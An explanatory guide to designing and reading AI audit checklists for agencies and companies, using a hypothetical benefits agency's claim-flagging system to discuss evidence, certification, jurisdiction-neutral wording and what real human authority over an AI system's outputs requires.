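# AI audit checklists for governments and companies: what they can assess and what they cannot certify

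## What an AI audit checklist is

An AI audit checklist is a form with fixed questions about an AI system and the people responsible for it. Whoever completes the form answers each question and attaches supporting evidence. Public agencies and companies use these forms to examine their own systems and question suppliers, and outside auditors use them to examine the agencies and companies.

Item 10.3.1 of the AI Verify Testing Framework is a typical checklist item. Singapore's Info-communications Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation published the framework's current version in 2025. The item reads "Define the role of the human in its oversight and control" and gives three examples: human-in-the-loop (a person approves each output before it takes effect), human-over-the-loop (a person supervises and can step in) and human-out-the-loop (the system acts alone). The respondent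 ticks Yes, No or N/A and can explain the answer in a text box. The evidence is internal documentation, such as a procedure manual, that defines the human's role. It can include rules on when a high-risk system needs management approval before launch. The organisation also needs a process for escalating disputes over an output, and a log of past disputes and their outcomes can help.

A "Yes" answer with the manual attached is good evidence that somebody wrote the role down, but weak evidence that anybody performs it. Item 3.4.1 of the same form gives better evidence of what happens in practice, because the evidence there is a log of the system's inputs and outputs, including whether a human accepted or rejected its recommendations. But the log entry can be the same whether an official studied a file for twenty minutes before accepting a recommendation or accepted it without reading.

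### A benefits agency and its flagged claims

A hypothetical public benefits agency uses an AI system to flag claims that look wrong. The system flags 1,000 claims a month, and an official reviews each one and decides what happens to it.

A software company built the system and sold it to the agency. Under the EU's AI Act, as defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. Here the company is the provider and the agency is the deployer, but an agency that built its own flagging tool would be both. The distinction matters for a checklist because the two organisations hold different evidence. The company has the training data and test results, while the agency has the procedure manual and the record of what happened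 to each claim.

Suppose the agency answers item 10.3.1. A manager ticks Yes, writes that the reviewing official decides every flagged claim and may dismiss the flag, and attaches four pages of the manual.

### Items, criteria and evidence

An item is one question or statement on the form, together with its permitted answers. A criterion is the stated requirement used to judge the answer. People often confuse the two, but an item alone may not settle what counts as a Yes. For example, the manager answered Yes to an item that doesn't specify how fully the manual must define the official's role, or whether the official must be able to dismiss a flag without a supervisor's signature. A usable criterion might be that the manual names the post that decides flagged claims and lets whoever holds that post dismiss a flag without anyone's approval.

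*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which adapts the methods of financial auditing to AI, requires audit criteria to be conditions that an auditor can verify or observe. They must also be clear enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from the evidence available during the audit. "The agency ensures appropriate human oversight" does not meet these requirements, because two competent auditors could read the same documents and disagree about whether the agency does so.

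*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the international standards body ISO, defines evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that are relevant to the criteria and verifiable. The manual qualifies, and so does the manager's account of how reviews work if an auditor can check it against something else. The auditor compares the evidence with a criterion and reaches a finding of conformity or nonconformity. If the criterion comes from a statute or regulation, the usual words are "compliance" and "non-compliance". Readers may therefore think that somebody checked for compliance with the law when an agency writes "compliant" on a form whose criteria came from its own policy.

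### One completed form, several uses

The manager's tick, the explanation and the four pages can serve several purposes unchanged. How much weight they carry depends on who judges them and by what criteria.

If the agency completes the form and nobody outside checks it, the form is a self-assessment, and the Yes is the agency's statement about itself. A self-assessment is still useful, because a manager who looks for the right pages of the manual and finds none has discovered a fault, perhaps before it hurt a claimant. But a claimant's lawyer who reads the form has only the agency's word. Paying a consultant to fill it in does not help much. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard vocabulary for testing, inspection and certification, classes work that an outsider does on an organisation's behalf and under its control as the organisation's own activity.

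Sources disagree on whether an internal audit counts as an audit. ISO's auditing guidelines count it as one, but *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* classes it as self-assessment. Readers outside the organisation are safer treating it as self-assessment. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders do not see internal audits as credible and independent, partly because organisations run them in different ways and rarely share the results.

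An independent audit is an examination against stated criteria by people who neither built nor run the system and do not depend on those who do. The auditor treats the manager's Yes as a claim to test. They read the four pages, ask several officials what they do when they disagree with a flag, and sample the month's 1,000 cases to see whether dismissed flags stayed dismissed. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* distinguishes this direct work from indirect verification, in which the organisation runs the assessments itself and the auditor examines the evidence it submits. A completed checklist lends itself to indirect verification, which saves effort in a large audit but protects less well against rubber-stamping.

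Assurance is the degree of confidence that the auditor's conclusion gives its reader. An auditor who traced 200 of the flagged claims provides more assurance than one who traced five, even if both write "conforms" beside item 10.3.1.

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a defined thing meets a defined standard. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, only a third party can certify, and an organisation's statement about itself is a "declaration". A completed form may be part of the evidence for a certificate, but it is not a certificate itself. A certificate also covers only the thing it names. One for the way the agency manages its AI systems could be based partly on the manager's four pages, and a reader could easily mistake it for a certificate that the flagging system picks the right claims. ISO/IEC adds that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a contractual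 or legal guarantee, and that the body that issued it can suspend or withdraw it if the requirements are no longer met.

Conformity assessment has a broad and a narrow meaning. ISO/IEC uses it for any demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements, including testing, inspection and certification. In product law, it means the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before it is sold or used. This narrow meaning is more useful for AI systems. Under it, the manager's Yes is much weaker evidence, because the procedure concerns the company's product. The company would need to show, for instance, that the software lets an official dismiss a flag, which the agency's manual cannot show. The term also does not imply an outside check. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers follow a procedure based on internal control for most of the high-risk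 uses in the AI Act's Annex III.

### What "governance-neutral" means

"Governance-neutral" has no settled definition. In plain terms, a governance-neutral checklist covers facts and evidence without assuming a particular law, management framework or kind of organisation. An agency or company in any country should be able to answer every question on it.

Galdon Clavell (2023) wrote *Checklist for AI Auditing* for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, and tied most groups of questions to articles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. One question is whether the organisation has appointed a Data Protection Officer and, if not, why. In a country whose law has no such post, a respondent would tick N/A, and the form would not show who oversees personal data. A version that works under any law might read: "Who in the organisation monitors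 the use of personal data, and which document gives that person the task?" A European agency could then name its Data Protection Officer, while a company elsewhere could name a lawyer or a security manager, or write "nobody", which is also useful to know. Other questions in the checklist need almost no change. For example, whether the organisation has put in place and documented a procedure to ensure human intervention in decisions is a question that makes sense anywhere once the article number is removed.

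A neutral checklist leaves out legal citations, the clause numbers of management standards, job titles that exist in only one legal system, and any verdict of compliance. Somebody still has to supply these, and they fit naturally in a separate mapping. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), for example, maps ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, to numbered items in AI Verify. It matches the standard's section on internal organisation, which covers roles and the reporting of concerns, with three accountability items and one on organisational matters. If the standard changes, the people who maintain the mapping can update it, and organisations can keep the evidence they have already collected.

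Most of AI Verify is not specific to any jurisdiction, and where local law matters, the organisation fills in the law that applies to it. For personal data, the evidence is an internal policy, which should follow three named Singapore guides if the organisation is in Singapore and the applicable data protection law if it is elsewhere. The publishers state that the document is not meant as an authoritative statement of the law.

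The benefits agency could give truthful, well-documented answers to every neutral question and still break the law, because none of the questions covered whether the statute on benefits allows automated flagging at all. Questions that are neutral between laws can still involve value judgments. Anyone who puts "Who can overrule the system?" on a form has already decided that somebody should be able to. Neutral and legal forms also both miss some issues. Galdon Clavell notes that an audit starts from an existing system, so the method does not prompt anyone to consider whether the system should exist.

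A company that screens job applications with AI would face the same questions as the benefits agency, with a recruiter in place of the official: whether the recruiter can put forward an applicant whom the system ranked low, where that power is written down, and how often the log records a recruiter using it. The applicable law differs a good deal between the two cases, but the evidence takes much the same form. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers some support for this. It applied one assurance framework to a document-tagging tool in a large private firm and a housing allocation tool in a public agency, and also drew on expert interviews. It found the framework usable in both settings and able to identify problems specific to each system. The researchers describe this evidence as early, and it covers only two cases, but those cases pair a private firm with a public agency,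 much as the comparison here does.

### Who issues these forms, and for whom

National audit offices, which examine how governments spend money and run services, write some of the most detailed checklists. The UK's National Audit Office produced an AI auditing catalogue and a helper tool with its counterparts in Brazil, Finland, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands. The catalogue turns AI risks into checklist expectations for each stage of a system's life, from governance and data quality to monitoring in live use. It is meant for auditors and for public bodies, which can read in advance what an auditor will expect of them. An earlier catalogue came with the *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, which Germany's audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, published with those of Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK. In Australia, the Queensland Audit Office (2025)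 wrote a checklist for people further from the technology, with questions on ethical risk for those who govern state and local bodies.

Data protection bodies focus more narrowly on the handling of personal data, and they may use a checklist for a different purpose. Galdon Clavell points out that an organisation may audit itself to show that it is accountable, whereas a supervisory authority may be collecting evidence of an infringement. Staff therefore have reason to answer the same question more or less carefully depending on who will read the answer.

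Government agencies also issue requirements to other agencies. *Statement 27*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, contains numbered criteria that agencies must meet when they test a system. Criterion 97 requires them to run tests that verify human oversight and control. This would be more demanding for the benefits agency than AI Verify's item 10.3.1, because a page from the manual would no longer be enough to meet it.

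Standards bodies such as ISO and IEC mostly supply definitions, requirements and guidance, which auditors and companies use to write their own questions. Companies' internal auditors and compliance teams either write a checklist or adopt a public one. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* page names developers, compliance teams, external auditors and policymakers as intended users, and lists Google, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore's Land Transport Authority among the organisations its makers consulted.

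Because so many organizations issue these forms, readers can't tell much about how deep an examination went from the word "audit" in the title. The DRCF, a forum of four UK digital regulators, uses "algorithmic auditing" for everything from checking governance documents to testing outputs and inspecting a system's inner workings. The benefits agency's four pages of manual would be enough for a check of governance documents but of little use for inspecting the system's inner workings.

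## Deciding what the form covers and writing its questions

Before writing any questions, a designer has to decide what the form examines, which stages of the system's life it covers, who will read it and how long it can be.

### What the form examines, and when

"The AI" can mean several things. Galdon Clavell distinguishes the model, which is the trained algorithm, from the system, which is the whole technology around it, including the data pipelines and the user interface. The process is wider still, running from when a piece of work arrives until somebody decides on it, and can include how people then use the decision. At the benefits agency, the model scores each claim, and the system is the software that reads in the claims and shows the flags to officials. The process begins when a claim arrives and ends when the agency pays or refuses it. A form can also cover the whole organisation,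 which may use a dozen AI systems.

The same question can have different true answers for different units. Suppose 400 of the month's 1,000 flagged claims had nothing wrong with them, so 40% of the model's flags were mistaken. If officials dismissed 300 of those 400 flags and upheld the 600 correct ones, the agency acted on 700 flags and was wrong about 100 of them, or roughly 14%. If a form asked for "the error rate", the company could correctly answer 40% and the agency 14%. Neither figure includes the faulty claims that the model never flagged.

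The process is the best unit for a form about what happens to claimants, because the final decision affects them. Galdon Clavell similarly argues that a model with excellent accuracy can still prove inefficient or harmful when an auditor follows it from start to finish. But the agency can't answer every question about the process, since the company holds the test results. Each item should therefore name its unit and the organisation that has to answer. A few items are about the organisation as a whole, such as whether the agency has a complete list of the AI it uses, which no record of the flagging system would show.

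Galdon Clavell divides the life of a machine learning system into training, operation and the decisions that follow, with later changes to the algorithm as a possible fourth stage. The checklist identifies eight points at which bias can enter, from how the world becomes data to how decisions affect the world. It places automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, in the decision stage, so a form limited to model testing would not cover officials who accept every flag.

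The National Audit Office's catalogue also covers change control, which is how an organisation manages changes to a system. Designers can easily leave this out. If the company tests its model in January and replaces it in March, the January results are genuine but describe software the agency no longer uses. One question can catch this: "Which version is in use, and which version did the attached tests examine?" Item 3.11.1 of AI Verify calls for evidence that would support the answer: a log of when and how the organisation deployed each model and which version it used.

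### Who reads it, and how long it can be

The checklist in the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* has 29 questions on two pages. It is for boards and executives, who could get through it in one meeting.

Auditors can handle more. According to the AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, the European audit offices wrote their 2020 white paper, which contained the earlier catalogue, for auditors who know some quantitative methods but are not experts in machine learning. Jan Roar Beckstrom, a data scientist at Norway's audit office, goes further in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, arguing that an auditor doesn't necessarily need highly specialised knowledge, because auditing the development of an AI system is much like auditing any other project. Two of the suggested questions are whether there is a clear goal and whether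 anyone can maintain the model once the outside consultants leave. An auditor with no training in statistics could ask the benefits agency both questions, but would struggle to find out whether the company had tested the model on its training data, which Beckstrom warns usually makes performance look better than it is.

One form rarely suits both boards and auditors. Alongside the catalogue, the UK's audit office has a separate guide with questions for audit and risk committees, according to Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies*. In the guide, the office tells committees to assess, among other things, whether the organisation is clear about why it uses AI.

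Galdon Clavell's checklist has well over a hundred questions, and AI Verify has thirteen items on transparency alone. A long form covers more topics, but people take shortcuts with it. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, recount that after a series of airline crashes in the 1980s, researchers found that pilots had missed critical actions because they skipped or combined checklist items they thought other checks made redundant. The World Health Organization kept its surgical checklist to 19 items and put the guidance in a larger packet. The same split suits an audit form, with short items on the form and the definitions and examples of evidence in a guide. Telling respondents which items they can skip also helps. AI Verify marks each item as applying to traditional AI, generative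 AI or both, so an agency with a simple scoring model can ignore the items on labelling AI-generated content.

### How four public forms are built

| Form | Arranged by | What an entry contains | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify | 11 principles, such as transparency and fairness | An outcome, a process and the evidence for it, with Yes, No or N/A and room to elaborate | Developers, compliance teams, external auditors |
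| National Audit Office and its five partners | Stage of the system's life | Expectations derived from AI risks, with a helper tool that lists the controls to look for | Public auditors and the bodies they audit |
| Galdon Clavell | Documents, a map of the system, then data, bias and testing | Questions to check against evidence, in groups that mostly cite GDPR articles | Auditors and data protection inspectors |
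| Queensland Audit Office | Eight areas of management | A question | Boards and executives |

AI Verify's three-part entry is the most useful of these designs because it makes the designer say what a process is for and what would prove that it exists. It also makes it easy to see when the evidence doesn't show that the outcome was achieved. In item 1.5.1, the outcome is that the organisation tells users whenever an incident has occurred, the process is to have procedures for doing so, and the evidence is a communication plan. An organisation could have a plan and tick Yes without ever having told anyone about an incident. A designer who borrows this structure should also ask for evidence of the outcome, such as a list of last year's incidents with the date of each notice.

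Some AI Verify items leave the criterion to the respondent. For item 3.6.1, the organisation runs the model several times on the same input and checks whether the outputs stay within limits the system's owner accepts. This is sensible because a benefits agency and a music service need different limits. But a Yes means little unless the owner records the limit and the reason for it.

Arranging a form by principle has a drawback too. AI Verify puts the log of accepted and rejected recommendations under reproducibility, so someone who opened only the pages on human oversight would miss it. Madaio and colleagues thought practitioners might find checklists arranged by stage easier to use, but noted that many have obvious gaps. One UK government workbook, for example, covered only data collection and analysis.

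The European Data Protection Board published Galdon Clavell's checklist as an outside expert's work, which does not necessarily reflect the Board's official position. The checklist's best feature is a small table near the front. For each document, such as a data-sharing agreement or a transparency report, the inspector records a link if it is available and a justification if it isn't. On a Yes/No/N/A form, the easiest way to avoid an awkward question is to answer N/A, and requiring a written reason makes that harder.

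The Queensland checklist has no space for evidence, and its publisher says it is not comprehensive. A completed copy would show that a board had considered the questions but would give an auditor little to examine.

### Neutral wording and legal precision

A neutral form asks only about facts, so it cannot ask whether an organisation has met a particular legal duty. For example, one of Galdon Clavell's questions on sending personal data abroad concerns adequacy decisions, in which the European Commission finds that a country outside the EU protects personal data well enough. A neutral question could ask which countries receive the data and under what contracts. Agencies in Canada and France could both answer it, but a French inspector would also need to know whether an adequacy decision covers each country, which the answer would not show.

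Some questions based on one jurisdiction's law are also useful in others. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits personal data to what a purpose requires, and Beckstrom recommends it as a good rule of thumb for auditors where the GDPR doesn't apply. An auditor anywhere can ask which personal data a model uses and why each kind is necessary. Using data without a good reason may break the law in one country and be only poor practice in another.

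The usual compromise is a neutral core with a legal annex for each jurisdiction. The annex lists the duties under one body of law, cites the core answers relevant to each duty, and adds any questions specific to that law. At the benefits agency, a core item might read "What does the agency tell a claimant whose claim the system has flagged, and when?", with a sample letter attached. A lawyer completing the annex would then record whether the law requires notice, within how many days, and whether the letter contains the required information. If the company sold its software to an agency in another country, that agency could use the same core with a different annex.

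The annex could also say how binding each entry is. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 people who audit AI or build tools for auditing it. One interviewee wanted regulators to sort their guidance into "must, could, should". "Must" would be the legal minimum, "should" a technically feasible way to comply, and "could" the ideal practice for organisations that want to do better.

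One objection to this design is that facts and law don't separate cleanly. Suppose a core question is how many decisions the system makes without a person. The agency answers "none", because an official reviews every flag. But if payment stops as soon as the system flags a claim, a court might regard the flag as a decision. The core questions should therefore describe events ("Does payment stop when the system flags a claim?") and avoid words that a statute might define. This helps, but no designer can foresee every legal distinction, so some annexes will have to include further questions about facts.

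Somebody also has to write and update the annexes. The best evidence on this comes from a study of fairness checklists. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports what happened when 13 practitioners from seven organisations were asked to adapt a general checklist to their own work. One who worked in healthcare described adding items on the US law that protects patients' information. Most participants thought project or product managers should do the adapting, but nearly all described unclear responsibility for some of the work, and one called the creation of the template "a gray zone". The study also describes a team that reused a documentation template for a dataset it believed was similar to an earlier one. The template lacked sections that turned out to matter. An agency that borrowed a neighbouring country's annex could make the same mistake. However,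 participants thought that adapting the checklist together also taught colleagues about fairness and gave them a shared vocabulary.

A busy agency could also file the neutral core without its annex, leaving readers to assume that it had dealt with the legal questions. The first page should state whether anyone has completed an annex, for which jurisdiction and when.

On balance, the compromise makes sense for companies that sell in several countries and for groups of audit offices that share a method. An agency that answers to only one body of law gains less from it and may do better to put the legal questions next to the factual ones, labelled so that staff can update them when the law changes.

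### How items go wrong

A quick way to test an item is to ask what a No would mean. If a No could mean more than one thing, the item needs rewriting.

The most common fault is combining two questions in one. One question in the Queensland checklist is whether the entity has "clear roles, accountability, and processes to monitor vendor performance" and to ensure compliance with ethical and contractual requirements. An agency that has appointed a contract manager but has no monitoring procedure could justify answering yes or no. Galdon Clavell's checklist often follows one question with another, such as whether a procedure for documenting the component exists and then whether it is implemented. These questions need separate boxes because many organisations have procedures that nobody follows.

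Double negatives make answers hard to interpret. Galdon Clavell, for example, asks whether the organisation has verified that the results do not correlate with certain variables that are not part of the process. A No could mean that nobody checked, or that somebody checked and found a correlation. It would be clearer to ask "Which personal characteristics, other than the model's inputs, has anyone compared with its results?" and then "What did they find?"

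Undefined words let the person answering set the standard. Galdon Clavell's checklist asks whether the chosen model is "appropriate in terms of simplicity and intelligibility, considering efficiency, quality and accuracy". It gives no rule for trading these five qualities against one another, and the company that chose the model will probably say Yes. "Adequate", "regularly" and "reasonable" cause the same problem. AI Verify says that organisations should store logs for a "reasonable duration", which could mean a month or ten years. A designer can define the word in the guide or ask for a quantity instead, such as "For how many months does the agency keep the logs?" Asking for a quantity is better for a neutral form because countries have different rules on how long to keep records.

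Some questions require a conclusion when they should require a fact. One question in Galdon Clavell's checklist is whether human supervision mechanisms exist to "ensure that results are bias-free". Nobody could honestly answer Yes without first doing the audit. Even then the answer would be doubtful, because Galdon Clavell notes in the same document that bias, in the technical sense of a deviation from a standard, may be necessary and desirable.

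### Three items rewritten for the benefits agency

The Queensland checklist asks whether the entity has "appropriate human oversight of decisions made or recommended by AI systems". The agency's manager would tick Yes, since an official reviews every flag. Three factual items, each with its own box, would show more:

- How many flagged claims did each official decide last month?
- How many of those flags did each official dismiss?
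- What was each official's median time between opening a claim and deciding it?

Suppose one official decided 250 flagged claims, dismissed none of the flags and took a median of 40 seconds per claim. An auditor would have reason to read that official's cases first. The figures wouldn't prove that the official did a poor job, because all 250 flags might have been right.

The question about monitoring vendors also needs splitting. For the agency, it could become:

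- Which post in the agency checks the company's work against the contract?
- On what date did the holder of that post last do so?
- Which terms of the contract had the company failed to meet?

If the second answer is "never", nobody has yet exercised the responsibility named in the first. A Yes to the original question would not have shown this.

The third weak item is whether the entity ensures that its AI systems "comply with data privacy, security, and confidentiality obligations". This asks the manager for a legal opinion on three subjects. The core of a neutral form could ask instead:

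- Which kinds of personal data does the flagging system read?
- Where does each kind come from?
- Which posts can view it?
- When does the agency delete it?

The question of whether the law permits all this belongs in the annex, with a lawyer's name beside the answer.

The more precise version has ten questions instead of three, and staff would have to extract figures from logs to answer them. Rewriting all 29 Queensland questions at the same rate would produce nearly a hundred, far too many for a board meeting. The Queensland Audit Office wrote its questions for boards to consider, and a broad question can start a useful conversation with managers. Such questions become a problem when somebody adds Yes and No boxes to them and calls the result an audit.

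### What designers have learned from practitioners

The question of whether a checklist should start conversations or collect evidence already came up in a 2020 study by Madaio and colleagues, one of the first to design an AI checklist with the people who would use it. The researchers worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They began with 14 interviews and drafted a fairness checklist with six stages, from envisioning a system to changing it after launch. In two rounds of workshops, participants stuck notes on items they wanted to change and coloured dots on those that would be especially easy or hard to carry out. The researchers revised the draft after each round.

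Participants said that fairness work in their companies depended on a few committed individuals, who risked being seen as troublemakers when they raised concerns. They hoped that a checklist would make raising concerns a normal part of the job. They wanted to use it at points when their teams already paused, and they expected each team to adapt it. Some items seemed hard to carry out however they were worded. For instance, teams typically monitored revenue and performance after launch but had no process for monitoring fairness.

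The researchers' main worry was that people would treat fairness as a matter of ticking boxes. They criticised existing checklists for reducing complicated decisions to Yes or No, and one participant warned that any item requiring a set number of things would be easy to game. The finished checklist therefore contains no thresholds and gives open instructions, such as to "scrutinize" a system's plan for possible harms to different groups.

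This is good advice for a team building a system, but "scrutinize" is too vague for an audit criterion. Factual items, including the rewritten ones above, avoid that problem but can be gamed. An official who knows that the form counts dismissed flags can dismiss a few each month. An organisation can reasonably use open prompts during development and factual items in the audit, as long as someone checks the factual answers against other records.

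The 2020 study recorded what practitioners wanted and feared, but did not test whether the checklist made any system fairer. Ojewale and colleagues later catalogued 390 tools for auditing AI and found 41 checklists and similar self-assessments, but only six methods for setting standards together with the people affected. Some of the practitioners they interviewed found checklists and similar resources too vague, while others complained that they focused on fairness and neglected subjects such as privacy and explainability. Ojewale and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 152 audit practitioners, only 7% of whom used a standardised framework for the whole audit.

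Good wording doesn't help much if nobody has a reason to answer carefully. In the interviews for *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML* (2024), seven participants said that practitioners often have no incentive to have the critical discussions that checklists are supposed to prompt. One of them, a health researcher, thought the questions were good but that asking them wasn't enough to get people to examine their own designs.

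Checklists have become more common. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners. In the early studies, few teams used fairness checklists in their daily work. By 2024, data scientists and product managers were adapting checklist items and building them into their existing tools, and some organisations had made compliance checklists mandatory. Tools were still poorly suited to particular uses and industries. Evidence on whether these practices work is limited, because 106 of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Designers therefore know much more about which checklists practitioners like and will use than about which ones lead them to find and fix faults.

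## Asking who has authority over the system

Answering Yes to "Is there a human in the loop?" shows only that a person takes part in the process. The benefits agency could truthfully answer Yes if its officials decided every flagged claim themselves, if they needed a supervisor's signature to dismiss a flag, or if they merely clicked "seen" before the software stopped the payment. The form would show the same answer in each case, even though a wrongly flagged claimant would much prefer that an official decide.

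FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about US federal agencies, argues that a reviewer can satisfy a requirement for human review on paper while lacking the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system. Whether the reviewer can challenge the system may also affect which legal rules apply. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a Dutch consultation document on data protection, equates a decision "based solely on automated processing" with one that lacks meaningful human intervention, so a decision with only a nominal reviewer may still count as solely automated.

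More exact labels, such as the three in item 10.3.1 of the AI Verify Foundation's form, help only a little. They describe when the person acts, which can matter. For high-risk systems, the human oversight guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), usually recommends review before the system acts rather than afterwards, because some harms are hard to undo. But the labels don't settle what the person may do. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) write in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* that knowing oversight matters does not determine its form, who should carry it out or at which stage.

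### Authority, ability and responsibility

A form should ask separately about formal authority, practical ability and responsibility. Formal authority is a recognised power to approve, refuse, override or stop, usually written into a manual, job description or contract. Practical ability means being able to use that power on an ordinary working day. Responsibility means having to answer for the outcome.

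People often have authority over a system, the ability to control it, or responsibility for its decisions without having all three. If an agency's manual lets officials dismiss the system's flags but the software requires a supervisor's code, the officials have authority they can't use on their own. A database technician may be able to shut the system down but have no permission to do so. If the agency gives an official 40 seconds per claim and then disciplines them for wrongly stopping a payment, the official is held responsible for a decision they had little chance of getting right.

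Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poorly designed oversight can leave people responsible for harm they lack the means to prevent, and that overseers may become scapegoats for designers or organisations. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had a meaningful choice. This is only one experiment, and it concerns perceptions, but it gives an agency reason to doubt that writing "the official is responsible" in a manual will make officials feel responsible.

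### Four conditions for effective oversight

The most useful account of what an overseer needs comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a collaboration between psychologists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they have all of the following:

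- Causal power, meaning the power to change the system or its effects. How much they need depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a tool that assesses university applicants may only need to be able to disregard its output and report problems to the provider.
- Epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation. The overseer should know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how they could intervene and what would happen if they did. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
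- Self-control, meaning that they can decide on an action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep paying attention.
- Fitting intentions, meaning that they want to do the job properly. A racist overseer of university admissions could meet the other conditions and use them to override high rankings for people of colour.

An overseer's causal power does not include what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a chance to give input that the workplace routinely ignores. The supervisor's code at the benefits agency would turn the officials' right to dismiss flags into a pseudo-option.

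For Sterz and colleagues, anyone who has causal power over a risk, epistemic access to it and self-control is morally responsible for dealing with it, and is effective if they also have fitting intentions. Several people can share the responsibility. If the agency's managers know that officials have too little time and could hire more staff, they are responsible too. Sterz and colleagues caution against reading this as a legal definition, because the law defines responsibility differently across fields and countries.

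The conditions don't convert directly into pass marks. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and the paper doesn't specify how much is enough in a given setting. The paper is also conceptual and draws on earlier research, so it doesn't show that workplaces meeting the conditions have fewer accidents. Fitting intentions are especially hard to assess with a form, because people who don't care won't say so, but a form can collect facts about the work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the conditions to the design of oversight jobs, suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely, though it accepts that designers may not be able to stop people with bad ones.

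### What to ask and what would answer it

Before looking at any outputs, an auditor should ask which position in the organization approved this use of the system. The best evidence is a signed and dated decision that names the version, the purpose and any conditions, which the auditor can compare with current use. If the director approved a tool for choosing which claims to review and the software now stops payments by itself, that approval does not cover what the system does today.

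Different people often hold the powers to refuse an output, suspend the system and end its use. At the agency, an official might dismiss one flag, an operations manager might switch the system off for a day, and only the director might cancel the contract. A log showing that dismissed flags stayed dismissed is good evidence of the official's power. For the operations manager, the evidence would be account permissions, a rota showing who is on duty and a record of the last shutdown. The director needs a termination clause and a workable plan for processing claims without the software. Gaube and colleagues note that relying on AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it, so after five years an agency may have the right to end the contract but no staff who remember how to select claims by hand.

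A form should then establish what the person sees before deciding. Reconstructing one real decision provides stronger evidence than describing the screen. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium platform, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Could the organisation show, six months later, what the clinician saw, including the confidence score, and which version of the model produced the recommendation? The agency could try this with one flag from last June.

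Time is easy to quantify. If four officials each have 50 hours a month for the 1,000 flagged claims, they have 12 minutes per claim. The rota and the case log together would support that figure. An attendance list is weak evidence of adequate training, because a course may cover only which buttons to press. According to Sterz and colleagues, showing people a system's errors during training can help them spot such errors later, so the form should require the course material, including the mistaken outputs it uses.

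An overseer's independence depends partly on their other duties. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must prevent unfair hiring and invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite more applicants who look less suitable. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward accepting AI outputs quickly. Useful evidence therefore includes each official's targets and appraisal criteria, and the post the official reports to.

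It is easy to leave out of an audit form what happens to staff who override the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, addressed this in a report on automated decisions, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The report recommends that operators be able to act independently without fear of repercussions, according to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025). Sterz and colleagues suggest that even having to file a report after each override may lead overseers to let a doubtful output stand if they think they couldn't explain the override well. But having to explain a decision can also make people more careful, and an agency has good reason to record why officials dismiss flags. It could require a short reason for upholding a flag as well as for dismissing one. An auditor can check this by counting the steps the software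 requires for each.

Authority over individual outputs means less if someone else can change what the system does. Suppose the company lowers the score at which its software flags a claim, and the number of flagged claims rises from 1,000 to 1,600 a month. Officials then have seven and a half minutes for each claim instead of 12, although nobody at the agency decided to spend less time on claims. The form should include a question about who can change the threshold, the system's goals and its access to data. The answer would be in a change log, a list of administrator accounts and any contract clause requiring the agency's consent to such changes.

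The last question is how an affected person reaches someone who can reverse the decision. A letter with a telephone number shows only that claimants can reach somebody. Item 1.6.1 on the AI Verify Foundation's form has a similar weakness, because a documented process for reporting harm satisfies it even if the people who receive the reports can't fix the problem. Better evidence would be a few past complaints, each traced from the claimant's first call to the restored payment, with the dates and the job title of the person who reversed the decision.

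### Article 14 as a source of items

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Auditors can draw many factual checklist questions from its text, which is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, but whether good answers would satisfy the Act is a separate legal matter.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design these systems with suitable interface tools so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The matching question for the software company is "Which screens and controls does the product give to the person overseeing it?" The agency should answer which of these its officials can open, since it may have bought a product with an excellent monitoring page but given access only to its IT department.

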